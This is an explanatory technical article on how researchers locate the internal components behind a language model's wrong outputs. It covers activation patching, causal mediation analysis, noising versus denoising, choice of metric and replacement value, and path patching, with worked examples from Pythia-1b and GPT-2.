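# Locating errors inside a trained neural network: methods, reliability and limits

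## What it means to locate an error in a network

Localisation means finding which internal parts of a trained neural network are responsible for a particular output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that examines the computations inside a network as well as its inputs and outputs. Much of this research explains correct answers, but the same methods can be used to diagnose wrong ones. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "diagnosis" for localisation in general.

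Locating an error in a network can mean several things. After the words "The key to the cabinets", for example, a language model should prefer "is" to "are", because the subject is "key", but sometimes it prefers "are". In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tested Pythia-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters, on pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. At the end of training, the model chose the right verb for both sentences in 94.8% of pairs. The remaining errors occurred when either the subject or the noun just before the verb was singular and the other was plural, as with "key" and "cabinets". One could locate such an error in the word "cabinets", in a step of the computation, or in the network's learned weights.

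### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one version, which processes text from left to right, as the standard architecture behind GPT, Gemini and Claude. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of 2,048 numbers in the case of Pythia-1b. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps at each token position. The network then applies a series of layers (16 in Pythia-1b), and each layer contains a set of attention heads and an MLP block. Both take the residual stream as input and add their output back to it. The final state is therefore a sum:

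final residual stream = token vector + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this sum as central to the field because it lets researchers split a model's computation into contributions from single components. But each later contribution depends on the earlier ones, so removing one term from the sum also changes the terms after it.

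Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head scores that position and the ones before it, mixes the information at those positions in proportion to the scores, and adds the result to the current position. In the example, the model has to choose the verb at the position of "cabinets", so some head must move the information that "key" is singular to that position. MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons, or feed-forward networks in some papers) consist of neurons and work on one position at a time. One set of a neuron's weights determines which patterns in the residual stream activate it, and another determines the direction it adds to the stream. Pythia-1b has 8 heads and 8,192 neurons per layer, for a total of 128 heads and 131,072 neurons.

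After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. In the agreement error, the model gives "are" a higher logit than "is".

Weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay the same for every input. Activations are the values that components produce on a particular input. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron in CodeLlama-7b, a model for writing code, that shows why the difference matters for errors. The model's task was to close brackets. After `print(str(str(str(123`, the right continuation is four closing parentheses, which the model's vocabulary contains as a single token. The neuron's output weights place the tokens for three and four parentheses at one end of a scale and the token for one parenthesis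 at the other. Its activation averages −1.04 on prompts that need one parenthesis, which favours the single parenthesis, and 1.29 on prompts that need four, which favours both four and three. The activation changes sensibly with the input, but the limitation is in the weights, which put three and four on the same side, so no activation can separate them.

### Three senses of "where"

The first place to look for an error is the input. If replacing "cabinets" with "cabinet" restores the correct verb, the plural noun contributed to the error. Input attribution methods score every token for its influence on the output, often by following gradients from the output back to the input. They take little compute and are useful for a first look. But as Barez and colleagues point out, they show which inputs matter but not necessarily how the model uses them, and different methods can give substantially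 different explanations of the same prediction.

Which internal components mattered is a separate question, and the main subject of what follows. Yao and colleagues break agreement into steps that any working mechanism has to perform: register the number of the subject, carry it to the position where the verb comes, and favour the matching verb form. A failure at any of these steps would produce the same "are". Neurons at "key" might register the singular too weakly, an attention head might carry over the number of "cabinets" instead, or a late MLP block might favour the wrong form despite receiving correct information. The output alone doesn't show which step failed, so a researcher has to change a component's activation during a run and see what happens to the answer. The main technique is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another.

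A model may pick the wrong letter on a multiple-choice question because it lacks the answer, or because it fails to connect the answer with its letter. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) separated the two causes with questions that contain their own answer. For example, a prompt states that corn is yellow, then asks for the colour of corn. Every model they tested could write the colour without error, but some did badly when they had to give the letter. The fault in those models was in linking the answer to its letter, so a search for missing knowledge would not have found it.

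Finally, "where" can refer to the weights that hold the fault. These are not always the weights of the component that mattered, because a component with sound weights will produce a bad activation if earlier layers feed it bad input. The error may therefore show up many layers away from the part that needs repair. Changing an activation affects one run, but changing a weight affects every input the model later processes, so a claim about faulty weights needs to be checked on other inputs as well. A location also does not carry over from one set of weights to the next. Yao and colleagues found that two heads controlled agreement in Pythia-1b early in training and a different head did so later, although the model's accuracy hardly changed in between.

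### Necessary and sufficient components

To test a component's role in an error, researchers change that component alone and let the later layers recompute. The component is necessary for the error if changing it removes the error. It is sufficient if changing it produces the error in a run that would otherwise go right. Researchers use the same terms for correct answers, where a component is sufficient if changing it restores the correct answer in a run that went wrong.

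It helps to state what a component is necessary or sufficient for, because a single experiment can support both descriptions. Suppose a researcher takes the output of one head on "The key to the cabinet", where the model gets the verb right, and inserts it into the failing run on "The key to the cabinets". If the model now prefers "is", the head's output in the failing run was necessary for the error, and the inserted output was sufficient to restore the correct answer. To test whether the faulty output is sufficient to cause the error, the researcher would have to insert it into the successful run, where the model might still prefer "is".

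Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use toy circuits to show that neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other. In one kind of circuit, either of two components is enough to produce the answer. Corrupting one leaves the answer intact, so neither is necessary, but restoring either one after both are corrupted brings the answer back. In another example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that responds to the combination raises the logit of "Prize". Corrupting the head or the neuron destroys the answer, so both are necessary. When the model runs on random words instead, restoring the neuron's output brings "Prize" back, but restoring the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still missing. The neuron passes the test for sufficiency only because its restored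 activation already includes the head's contribution.

In real networks both properties come in degrees. Yao and colleagues measure them with the agreement gap, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two verbs. In the final Pythia-1b the gap is 3.48, which makes the right verb roughly thirty times as probable as the wrong one. They test necessity by replacing a component's activation with its average over many sentences:

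necessity = (gap before − gap after averaging) / gap before

A score of 1 means that the preference for the right verb has vanished. For sufficiency they take the activation from the partner sentence, with "keys" in place of "key", and compare the resulting shift with the shift that comes from changing the sentence itself:

sufficiency = (gap before − gap after swapping) / (gap before − gap on the partner sentence)

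If the gap were 3.5 on one sentence and −3.5 on its partner, a swap that brought the gap to zero would score 50%, because it would have half the effect of changing the word. The researchers then looked for the smallest group of neurons at the subject's position that reached at least 50% on both scores. At one point in training, 21 neurons were enough.

Such a result describes an average over many sentences, and on single examples a component can have one of the two properties without the other. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports tests on models that answer questions about images. In one setting, restoring selected components recovered about 85% of the answers after a blank grey image had replaced the original. Yet the components were both necessary and sufficient in only 15% of examples, so for most questions the model could also reach its answer without them. *Causality is Key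 for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises the common practice of treating a successful patch as evidence for "the" mechanism behind a behaviour. The patch shows that the components are enough to shift the output, but not whether they were needed or whether other components would have worked equally well.

### Where and why

Finding a component that passes both tests locates the error but does not explain it. Suppose a letter to Leeds ends up in Bristol, and the tracking record shows that it went the wrong way at a sorting office in Birmingham. A clerk who intercepts the letter there and puts it on the right van corrects the error, which confirms the location, but the clerk may still not know why it happened. The sorting machine may have been faulty, or it may have worked correctly on a postcode that the sender got wrong. The remedy is to repair the machine in the first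 case and to tell the sender in the second.

### Origins in causal mediation analysis

The idea of testing intermediate steps in language models by intervention came from statistics. Causal mediation analysis estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) describes a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The direct effect is what the drug would do if each patient took only as much aspirin as they would without the drug. The indirect effect is what would happen if patients went without the drug but took the aspirin that it would have led them to take. Measuring either effect requires knowing what would happen to the same patient with and without the drug, which researchers cannot observe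 in an ordinary trial.

A neural network removes that obstacle, since a researcher can run it twice on any input and set any activation to any value. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used this to study gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. To find a neuron's indirect effect, the researchers kept "nurse" in the sentence and set only that neuron to the value it takes for "man", which is a graded test of sufficiency. To find the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" and held the neuron at its value for "nurse", which shows how much of the change occurs without the neuron's response.

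They tested attention heads in a similar way, on sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In the small version of GPT-2, intervening on 10 heads had as much effect as intervening on all 144. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, which lowered the total for all 144.

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) introduced the interchange intervention. The researchers studied how BERT, an earlier language model from Google, judges whether one sentence follows from another. They wanted to know where it stored the relation between two key words, such as "elms" and "trees". Probes, small classifiers trained to detect a property in a model's activations, found the relation at 34 of the 36 sites examined, which gave little indication of which site the model relied on. The researchers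 therefore replaced the vector at one site with the vector from a different example, and checked whether the answer changed as it should if that site held the relation. After about seven million swaps, the largest group of examples in which this always held had 98 members, out of 2,678 in the dataset. This was partial evidence that the site held the relation.

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues turned the procedure into a general method and illustrated it with a network that adds three numbers. To test the hypothesis that one site holds the sum of the first two, a researcher stores that site's activation on the input 4, 5, 6 and inserts it while the network processes 1, 2, 3. The output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6, and any other result counts against the hypothesis. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) later built a broader formal theory in which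 interchange interventions are central. Researchers now use "causal mediation analysis", "interchange intervention", "causal tracing" and "activation patching" for overlapping versions of one operation, and Heimersheim and Nanda show that the versions differ chiefly in where the replacement activation comes from and which run receives it.

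## Choosing the error, the comparison and the measure

A model that writes "are" after "The key to the cabinets" could have written "is" instead, or "in", as in "The key to the cabinets in the kitchen". Asking why it did not write "is" leads to components that handle singular and plural, while asking about "in" leads to components that determine whether the phrase continues. Every localisation explains why the model wrote one token rather than another. The result depends on which token the analyst tries to explain, what they compare the failing run with, and how they measure a change in the output.

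### The wrong token and its alternative

A language model reads its own earlier output as input. Once it has written a wrong number, it may do every later sum correctly and still get wrong results. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the error as the earliest token at which the output leaves a correct path. The paper covers failures on benchmarks for following instructions, mathematics, coding and agent tasks, in which a model uses software tools. In an agent task, the error is the first token that commits the model to an action from which it can no longer succeed, such as the start of the wrong tool's name. Four language models each proposed a token, and people checked the cases in which at least two agreed. The position of an error was often slightly uncertain. On three benchmarks, at least two models chose exactly the same token in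 56% to 74% of cases, and tokens within three places of each other in 87% to 89%.

The analyst then needs a contrast token, the better token that the model passed over. One prompt asked for a travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare without any commas, and the model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. The contrast token was "and". Tan and colleagues look for the highest-ranked suitable token among the model's own ten best candidates, then among those of a stronger model, and choose by hand if both fail. They also require that substituting the contrast token leads to a correct answer. This rule ensures that the token affected the outcome, but it excludes errors that no single token would have prevented, and only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark, yielded a usable pair. The researchers tried three other contrast tokens for each of 12 failures. On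 average, 7.5 of the 10 input tokens that contributed most to the error stayed the same, so the exact choice of contrast token mattered only moderately in this small sample.

The token at which an answer goes wrong may not look wrong. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in which a small Llama model went wrong at an ordinary word or punctuation mark. In one, the model put a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left out the birthday host. When the researchers weakened an internal bias toward common tokens, the model wrote "invited" instead of the comma and solved the problem. A reader looking for the first false statement would have picked a later token.

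A more systematic way to find such a turning point is to sample many continuations from each successive token and record how they end. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a joke that turns toxic, where the average toxicity of the continuations jumps from 0.1 to 0.7 at one token. If the average rises gradually over a whole paragraph, no single token is responsible for the error, and the earliest-token rule picks out one small step among many. Tan and colleagues leave such cumulative errors to future work and suggest comparing whole phrases or reasoning steps.

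The rule also fits poorly when a model makes a mistake and then corrects it. Partly for this reason, the same researchers switched off the models' written reasoning on three of their four benchmarks. When they switched it on for 21 failures, the wrong token and its alternative changed in four of them. If one step contains several unrelated mistakes, the rule finds only the first. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) instead asks a language model to list every token that independently makes a step wrong, leaving out errors inherited from earlier tokens.

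There is some evidence that the decisive tokens tend to come early. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), the strongest disagreements between models were most common about 5% of the way through an answer and rare by 20%. Two models can disagree without either being wrong, so these disagreements are only a guide to where errors might be.

### What to compare the failing run with

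The most controlled comparison is with a similar prompt that the model answers correctly. The difference between the prompts determines what patching can find. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates components that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates those that identify the language. Patching misses components that respond to both prompts in the same way. For example, if the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it cannot reveal what makes the model answer with a country.

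Adding noise to the prompt avoids the need for a second prompt. The researcher adds random numbers to the vectors of the key tokens, which blurs the information in them, and then looks for activations that restore the original answer. This can show which components carry information about those tokens, but it supplies no alternative answer. It also suits correct answers better than errors, because noise improves a failing run only if it happens to blur the misleading part of the prompt, such as "cabinets".

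Researchers can compare a wrong answer with a right answer to the same prompt, which keeps the question constant. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so one prompt can produce both, and OpenAI researchers have used such pairs. However, the model's activations are identical in both runs until the two texts diverge. The right answer therefore supplies a contrast token but no different activations to patch in where the error occurs.

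Comparing a model with a stronger one can show what information the weaker model failed to use. In the itinerary example, Tan and colleagues found that in a model with 4 billion parameters, the word "commas" in the instruction counted clearly against writing a comma, but in a model with 0.6 billion it did not. The two models differ in the number of layers and the length of their vectors, so a researcher cannot simply copy an activation from one to the other. The comparison relies on a separate analysis of each model, with no experiment connecting them. Checkpoints from different stages of one model's training do have matching parts, but a part may change its role between checkpoints, as the agreement heads in Pythia-1b did.

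The last option is to replace an activation with its average over many inputs. This removes whatever was specific to the failing prompt and doesn't require a second prompt to pair with it. It can show that the error depended on the component's response to this prompt, but not which part of that response caused the error. Some researchers use zero instead of an average, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a component, and there is no reason to assume it is neutral.

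Researchers often resort to noise, averages or other models because real failures rarely come with a matched correct prompt. Patching position by position requires two prompts that line up token for token. That is easy for a sentence about a landmark, but harder for the agent failures in Tan and colleagues' collection, whose inputs averaged about 12,000 tokens. There may also be no small edit that makes the model succeed, and rewriting the problem until it does can change so much that the comparison no longer isolates the cause of the failure.

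Tests of the methods themselves mostly avoid this difficulty. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, a benchmark for localisation methods that pairs every prompt with a fixed second prompt. In the half that concerns single concepts, they discarded every example in which the model answered either prompt wrongly, so a good score there is little evidence of how well a method performs on errors.

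### Three measures of the output

The simplest measure is the probability of the right token. A model computes it from the logits by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

probability of "is" = e^(logit of "is") / sum of e^(logit) over all tokens

The logit difference compares only two tokens:

logit difference = logit of "is" − logit of "are"

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output with that of the reference run. If P is a token's probability in the reference run and Q its probability in the run under test, then

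KL divergence = sum over all tokens of P × ln(P / Q)

It is zero when the two outputs are identical and grows as they move apart.

These measures can rank components in opposite orders. Suppose a model's vocabulary has only three tokens, "is", "are" and "in", and the reference run is on "The key to the cabinet". Changing component A in the failing run raises the logit of "is" by 1, while changing component B lowers the logit of "in" by 4.

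| Run | Logits of "is", "are", "in" | Probability of "is" | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference run | 3, 2, 4 | 24.5% | 1 | 0 |
| Failing run | 1, 2, 4 | 4.2% | −1 | 0.25 |
| Failing run, A changed | 2, 2, 4 | 10.7% | 0 | 0.08 |
| Failing run, B changed | 1, 2, 0 | 24.5% | −1 | 1.15 |

Measured by probability, changing B repairs the error completely and changing A repairs it only partly. Measured by logit difference, changing A repairs half the error and changing B repairs none of it, because the logit for "are" still exceeds the logit for "is" by as much as before. Measured by KL divergence, changing A brings the output closer to the reference run and changing B moves it further away.

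Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when measures give different results. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logits depend almost linearly on its final state, so a component's contribution to the logit difference is roughly independent of what the others contribute. Its effect on probability depends heavily on the starting probability, so adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Measures that only record whether the answer is right are even cruder, because they attribute the whole change to whichever component switches the answer between right and wrong.

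The logit difference rises when the right token's score goes up, but also when the wrong token's score goes down. This is a particular problem when studying errors. In a failing run the wrong token has the higher score, so a patch that only damages the model and makes its output more random will look like a partial repair. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two tokens separately.

### Zhang and Nanda's experiments

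In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) were the first to test systematically how much these choices matter. They took prompts that models handle well and corrupted them, either by adding noise to key tokens or by replacing those tokens with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". They then restored activations from the original run. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors. The tasks were recalling facts, identifying people in a sentence, completing a range of years, completing Python documentation and doing arithmetic. The models ranged from a four-layer network to GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

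The test on facts used 145 pairs of prompts and GPT-2 XL, and restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, but with token replacement the peak was barely visible. Across several window sizes, the noise peak was two to five times as high as the token-replacement peak. When GPT-J did addition and subtraction, however, token replacement gave the sharper picture, with the effect up to four times as concentrated as with noise. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed.

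The second main test used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the small version of GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". Other researchers had already mapped the attention heads involved, so Zhang and Nanda could check their results against that work. They counted a head as detected if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the average. Noise and token replacement detected different sets of heads. By two of the three measures, noise made one head appear harmful, although the earlier work had found that it helps the model notice the repeated name.

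The researchers suspected that noise disrupts the model in ways that no normal text would. Three heads, called name movers, copy a name to the output. On intact sentences, they gave "Mary" an average of 58% of their attention. After token replacement, they behaved the same way with the names reversed, but after noise they gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the heads that guide the name movers fully recovered the answer after token replacement, but recovered only about half of the logit difference after noise. The researchers called this evidence tentative.

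On the task about years, the model had to complete sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Token replacement identified four heads that earlier studies had also found, while noise identified a scattered and mostly different set. On the documentation task, however, every combination of corruption and measure identified the same two heads, which had the largest effects.

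The results also depended on which token the researchers corrupted. When they changed the second "John", they missed at least two of the three name movers. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they found all three in most versions of the experiment, but never found the heads that guide the name movers.

Their comparison of measures showed that probability can miss components that work against the right answer. Two heads in the small GPT-2 lower the probability of "Mary". In the corrupted run, that probability was only 3%, so no head could lower it by more than 3 percentage points, and a head had to lower it by 2.7 points to be detected. One of the two heads lowered it by only 2.2 points, so probability missed that head, but the logit difference detected it. After a stronger corruption that replaced all the names, the probability of "Mary" was 0.05%, and probability missed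 both heads. This is a serious drawback in a search for errors, because a component that works against the right answer may be what the researcher is looking for.

The experiments also tested restoring several layers together. If layers acted independently, restoring five at once would have the same effect as five separate restorations added together. In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of joint restoration was 1.40 times the peak of the summed single-layer effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring a whole window may keep corrupted information from re-entering between the layers, or the layers may do something together that none does alone. In either case, the effect belongs to the window, and assigning it to the middle layer overstates how precisely the experiment located it. Zhang and Nanda recommend testing single layers first, replacing tokens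 instead of adding noise where possible, and using the logit difference as the measure.

Later work has largely supported their concern. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) varied the strength of the noise from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small and found that the set of important connections changed with it. They recommend repeating an analysis at several strengths. They also used gradient-based estimates to compare average activations with activations from a partner prompt, as replacements, in a Llama model with a billion parameters. The two circuits shared 57% of their combined connections on the task about years, but 96% on subject–verb agreement. In some cases the choice makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add one too many to every sum.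 Removing a group of heads returned the model to ordinary addition whether the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with zeros, averages or values specific to each prompt.

### Choosing a replacement value

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, offer an explanation for why results depend so much on the replacement value. Replacing an activation can harm the model by deleting information that later components need, but it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Suppose a head carries the information that "key" is singular. Replacing its output with one from a sentence about "keys" removes "singular" but also inserts "plural". A researcher who wants to know how much the model relies on the head should count only the effect of removing "singular".

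Their solution is to use the constant that does the least damage. For a component A and a set of inputs, optimal ablation uses the value

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss when A is fixed at a

The loss measures how far the intervention moves the model's output, and a* is the constant activation that minimizes it. Because a* is the same for every input, it carries no information about any particular one. Zeros and averages are also constants, so neither can give a lower loss. Activations drawn at random from other inputs can't either, because their loss is an average of the losses from many constants. Li and Janson conclude that any damage these methods do beyond that of a* must come from spoofing. They find a* by gradient descent, starting from the average activation.

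On the sentences about John and Mary, the extra damage was large. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss with zeros, 18% of that with randomly drawn activations and 33% of that with averages. Li and Janson also repeated the experiment on facts in GPT-2 XL, using a trained constant instead of noise. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with a peak of 20.2% with noise. In layers 15 to 23, which seem unimportant, the average effect fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant.

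This is a good argument against measuring a component's importance by the damage done when its output is replaced with zeros or an average, but optimal ablation is less suited to diagnosing a single error. It needs a set of similar inputs to train the constant on. It also measures distance from the model's original output, which in a failing run is the wrong answer, so a component will get a high score whether removing it corrects the error or produces a different one. Measuring the loss against the correct answer would separate the two cases.

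Mueller and colleagues tested a simplified version of optimal ablation in their benchmark and found no general advantage for it. On the sentences with two names, circuits found in the small GPT-2 with partner prompts had an error score of 0.03, against 0.29 with averages and 0.30 with optimal constants. But the scoring also used partner prompts, which favours circuits found in the same way. The researchers also trained a small network to contain a known circuit, so that they could check each method's results against it. On that network the differences were small and partner prompts came last, scoring 0.73 out of 1, against 0.77 for optimal constants and 0.78 for averages.

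## Activation patching step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know which attention heads led a model to prefer "are" after "The key to the cabinets". The reference run is on "The key to the cabinet", where the model prefers "is". Activation patching then takes five steps:

1. Run the model on the reference prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on the failing prompt and record the logit difference between "is" and "are".
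3. Run it on the failing prompt again, but overwrite one head's output with the stored one and let the later layers finish the computation.
4. Record the new logit difference.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other head.

Each repetition starts again from the original failing run. Later components respond to the new value, and their responses count towards the head's effect.

A change of 3 in the logit difference means little without knowing how far apart the two runs were. Researchers therefore usually divide by that gap, as Zhang and Nanda do:

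normalised effect = (patched − failing) / (reference − failing)

Suppose the logit difference is −2 in the failing run, +4 in the reference run and +1 after patching. The normalised effect is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch closes half the gap. It also corrects the answer, because any patch that closes more than a third of this gap makes the logit difference positive.

Most effects lie between 0 and 1, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a patch can overshoot the reference run or push the model the wrong way. In the example, a patched logit difference of +5.5 would score 1.25, and one of −3.5 would score −0.25. The formula is unreliable when the gap between the two runs is small. If the failing run had a logit difference of −0.1 and the reference run +0.1, a shift of only 0.1 would also score 0.5.

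### Denoising and noising

Putting correct activations into the failing run, as in the steps above, is called denoising. In noising, researchers put activations from the failing run into the reference run and check whether the output gets worse. Despite the name, noising does not require random noise.

The labels "noising" and "denoising" depend on which prompt the researcher treats as correct. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes experiments on Qwen3-4B with 160 prompt pairs, where one prompt leads to a "short" answer and the other to a "long" one. Either answer can be treated as correct, so noising one prompt is the same operation as denoising the other. When one of the two runs contains an error, the labels are fixed, and noising and denoising test different things.

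Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with two toy circuits, in which a component C takes the outputs of A and B as input. Suppose A and B are both correct in the reference run and both faulty in the failing run. The logit difference is +4 when C gives the right result and −2 when it does not.

In an OR circuit, C needs only one correct input. Denoising A supplies one, so the logit difference rises from −2 to +4 and the error disappears. Noising A in the reference run has no effect, because B is still correct. The same is true of B, so a researcher who used only noising would miss both.

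In an AND circuit, component C needs correct input from both A and B. Restoring A alone (denoising) doesn't repair the faulty run, because B is still faulty, but corrupting A alone (noising) is enough to break the reference run. A researcher who only denoised components one at a time would therefore miss both A and B.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third circuit, the ADDER, in which A and B contribute independently. If each correct input adds 3 to the logit difference, patching in either direction gives the same effect.

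| Circuit | Logit difference after denoising A | Logit difference after noising A | Gain from denoising | Loss from noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| AND | −2 | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Denoising is the natural place to start when diagnosing an error, because it tests whether a change would have corrected the answer. A positive result means that the inserted activation was sufficient to correct the answer in that run. But a component that scores zero may still be faulty. In the AND circuit, A and B are both faulty and either fault alone would have caused the error, so repairing only one of them changes nothing. Noising tests whether the correct answer in the reference run depended on a component, and it can miss components that have a substitute.

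Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two directions differ by an exact amount, which they call the interaction:

interaction = reference − denoised − noised + failing

Each term is the logit difference in one of four runs. The loss from noising equals the gain from denoising plus the interaction, which measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. For component A, the interaction is −6 in the OR circuit, +6 in the AND circuit and 0 in the ADDER.

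Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several models by noising and by denoising, then measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In the small GPT-2, the correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the prompts in each pair differed by one word. For the sentences about John and Mary, it was 0.919 when the second prompt swapped the names, but only 0.509 when it used different names. In the medium-sized GPT-2, the correlation with different names fell to 0.15, so a researcher would have picked largely different heads depending on the direction. Closely matched prompts reduce the problem, but they are rarely available for real errors, which is a good reason to run both directions.

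Chen and colleagues used the disagreement to classify connections between components. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. They then checked the labels in the small GPT-2 by removing one or two connections into the same component. In AND groups, removing two connections did little more damage than removing one. In OR groups, removing one had little effect, and in ADDER groups, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one. Almost all the connections in OR groups came from heads with the same function, as expected if they are substitutes. However, the labels depend on how many connections the researcher keeps from each direction. If noising contributes many more than denoising, some ADDER connections will be mislabelled AND.

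### Why a repair can miss most of the circuit

A set of components can restore the answer without including the whole circuit. Suppose A feeds B and B feeds C, while D feeds E and E feeds F, and the output needs both C and F. Restoring B and E together restores the answer. The reference run computed B's activation from a correct A, so the restored value already includes A's contribution and gives C a correct input. The same applies to D, E and F. Heimersheim and Nanda call such a set a cross-section of the circuit. Restoring A and D, or C and F, would also work, whereas noising the components one at a time would detect all six.

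This matters for errors because the fault may have started in A, and B may have processed a bad input correctly. One way to trace the fault back is to look for the earliest components that still correct the answer when restored. If continued far enough, this search always ends at the input, since replacing "cabinets" with "cabinet" corrects everything computed from it.

Replacing the whole residual stream at the last position after the final layer always restores the reference answer, whatever the model or error, so a perfect score there is no evidence of where the error arose.

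A successful patch also relies on the components that the researcher left alone. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) looked for heads in Pythia-410m that respond to how often two symbols appear in a prompt. They tested each set of heads in two ways. First, they set the heads' outputs to zero and measured how much of the response disappeared. Then they inserted average outputs from prompts with the opposite counts and measured how closely this reproduced the response. With the symbols in one order, zeroing a single head removed 91% of the response, and patching it reproduced the response to within 3%. In the reverse order, zeroing 12 heads removed only 66%, and patching them reproduced the response to within 24%. Li and colleagues note that a high score on the second test does not prove that the heads could produce the response without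 the rest of the network.

### Layers, heads, neurons and positions

The researcher also has to decide how much to replace at once. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with large parts, such as the residual stream at one layer and position, and moving to smaller ones later.

The "cabinet" and "cabinets" prompts differ only in their last word, so all activations at earlier positions are identical and patching them does nothing. Replacing the whole residual stream at the last position restores the answer completely at every layer, because it replaces everything that differs. With these prompts, the researcher therefore has to test heads and MLP blocks separately.

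Testing the residual stream is more useful if the prompts continue past the word that differs, as in "The key to the cabinets in the kitchen". Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at "cabinets", so only a patch there can help. After the last layer, only the state at "kitchen" affects the next word. The position where a patch works must therefore change somewhere in between, and the researcher can search the layers where it changes for heads that carry the misleading plural forward, testing them one by one. The next step is to test the neurons of any MLP block that has a large effect. Testing smaller parts locates the error more precisely, but each part's effect may be too small to detect.

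Testing smaller components also takes more computation. Each pair of prompts requires two forward passes for the original runs and one more for each component tested. In Pythia-1b, testing all 128 heads takes 130 passes, while testing all the neurons takes 131,074. Testing each position separately multiplies the number of patched runs by the length of the prompt. For an agent failure with 12,000 tokens of input, the average in Tan and colleagues' collection, testing just the residual stream at every layer and position of a 16-layer model would take 192,000 patched runs. The Qwen3-4B experiments covered three kinds of activation in each of 36 layers, for 160 pairs and in both directions, which required 34,560 patched runs for a single position. Researchers therefore often use gradient-based estimates to decide what to patch.

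### Path patching

Ordinary patching does not show how a component influenced the answer. If replacing head A's output corrects an error, A may have acted only through a later head B, or it may have affected the output directly while B strengthened or weakened its signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that these two cases look the same in ordinary patching, but that researchers can tell them apart by testing a single connection.

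Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced a method for this called path patching. It tests the connection from a sender, such as head A, to a receiver, such as head B, in four passes:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and store all activations.
2. Do the same for a second prompt.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the second prompt. Hold every other head at its original value, so that the change cannot travel through them, and record what the receiver now computes.
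4. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the recorded value, and let everything after it respond.

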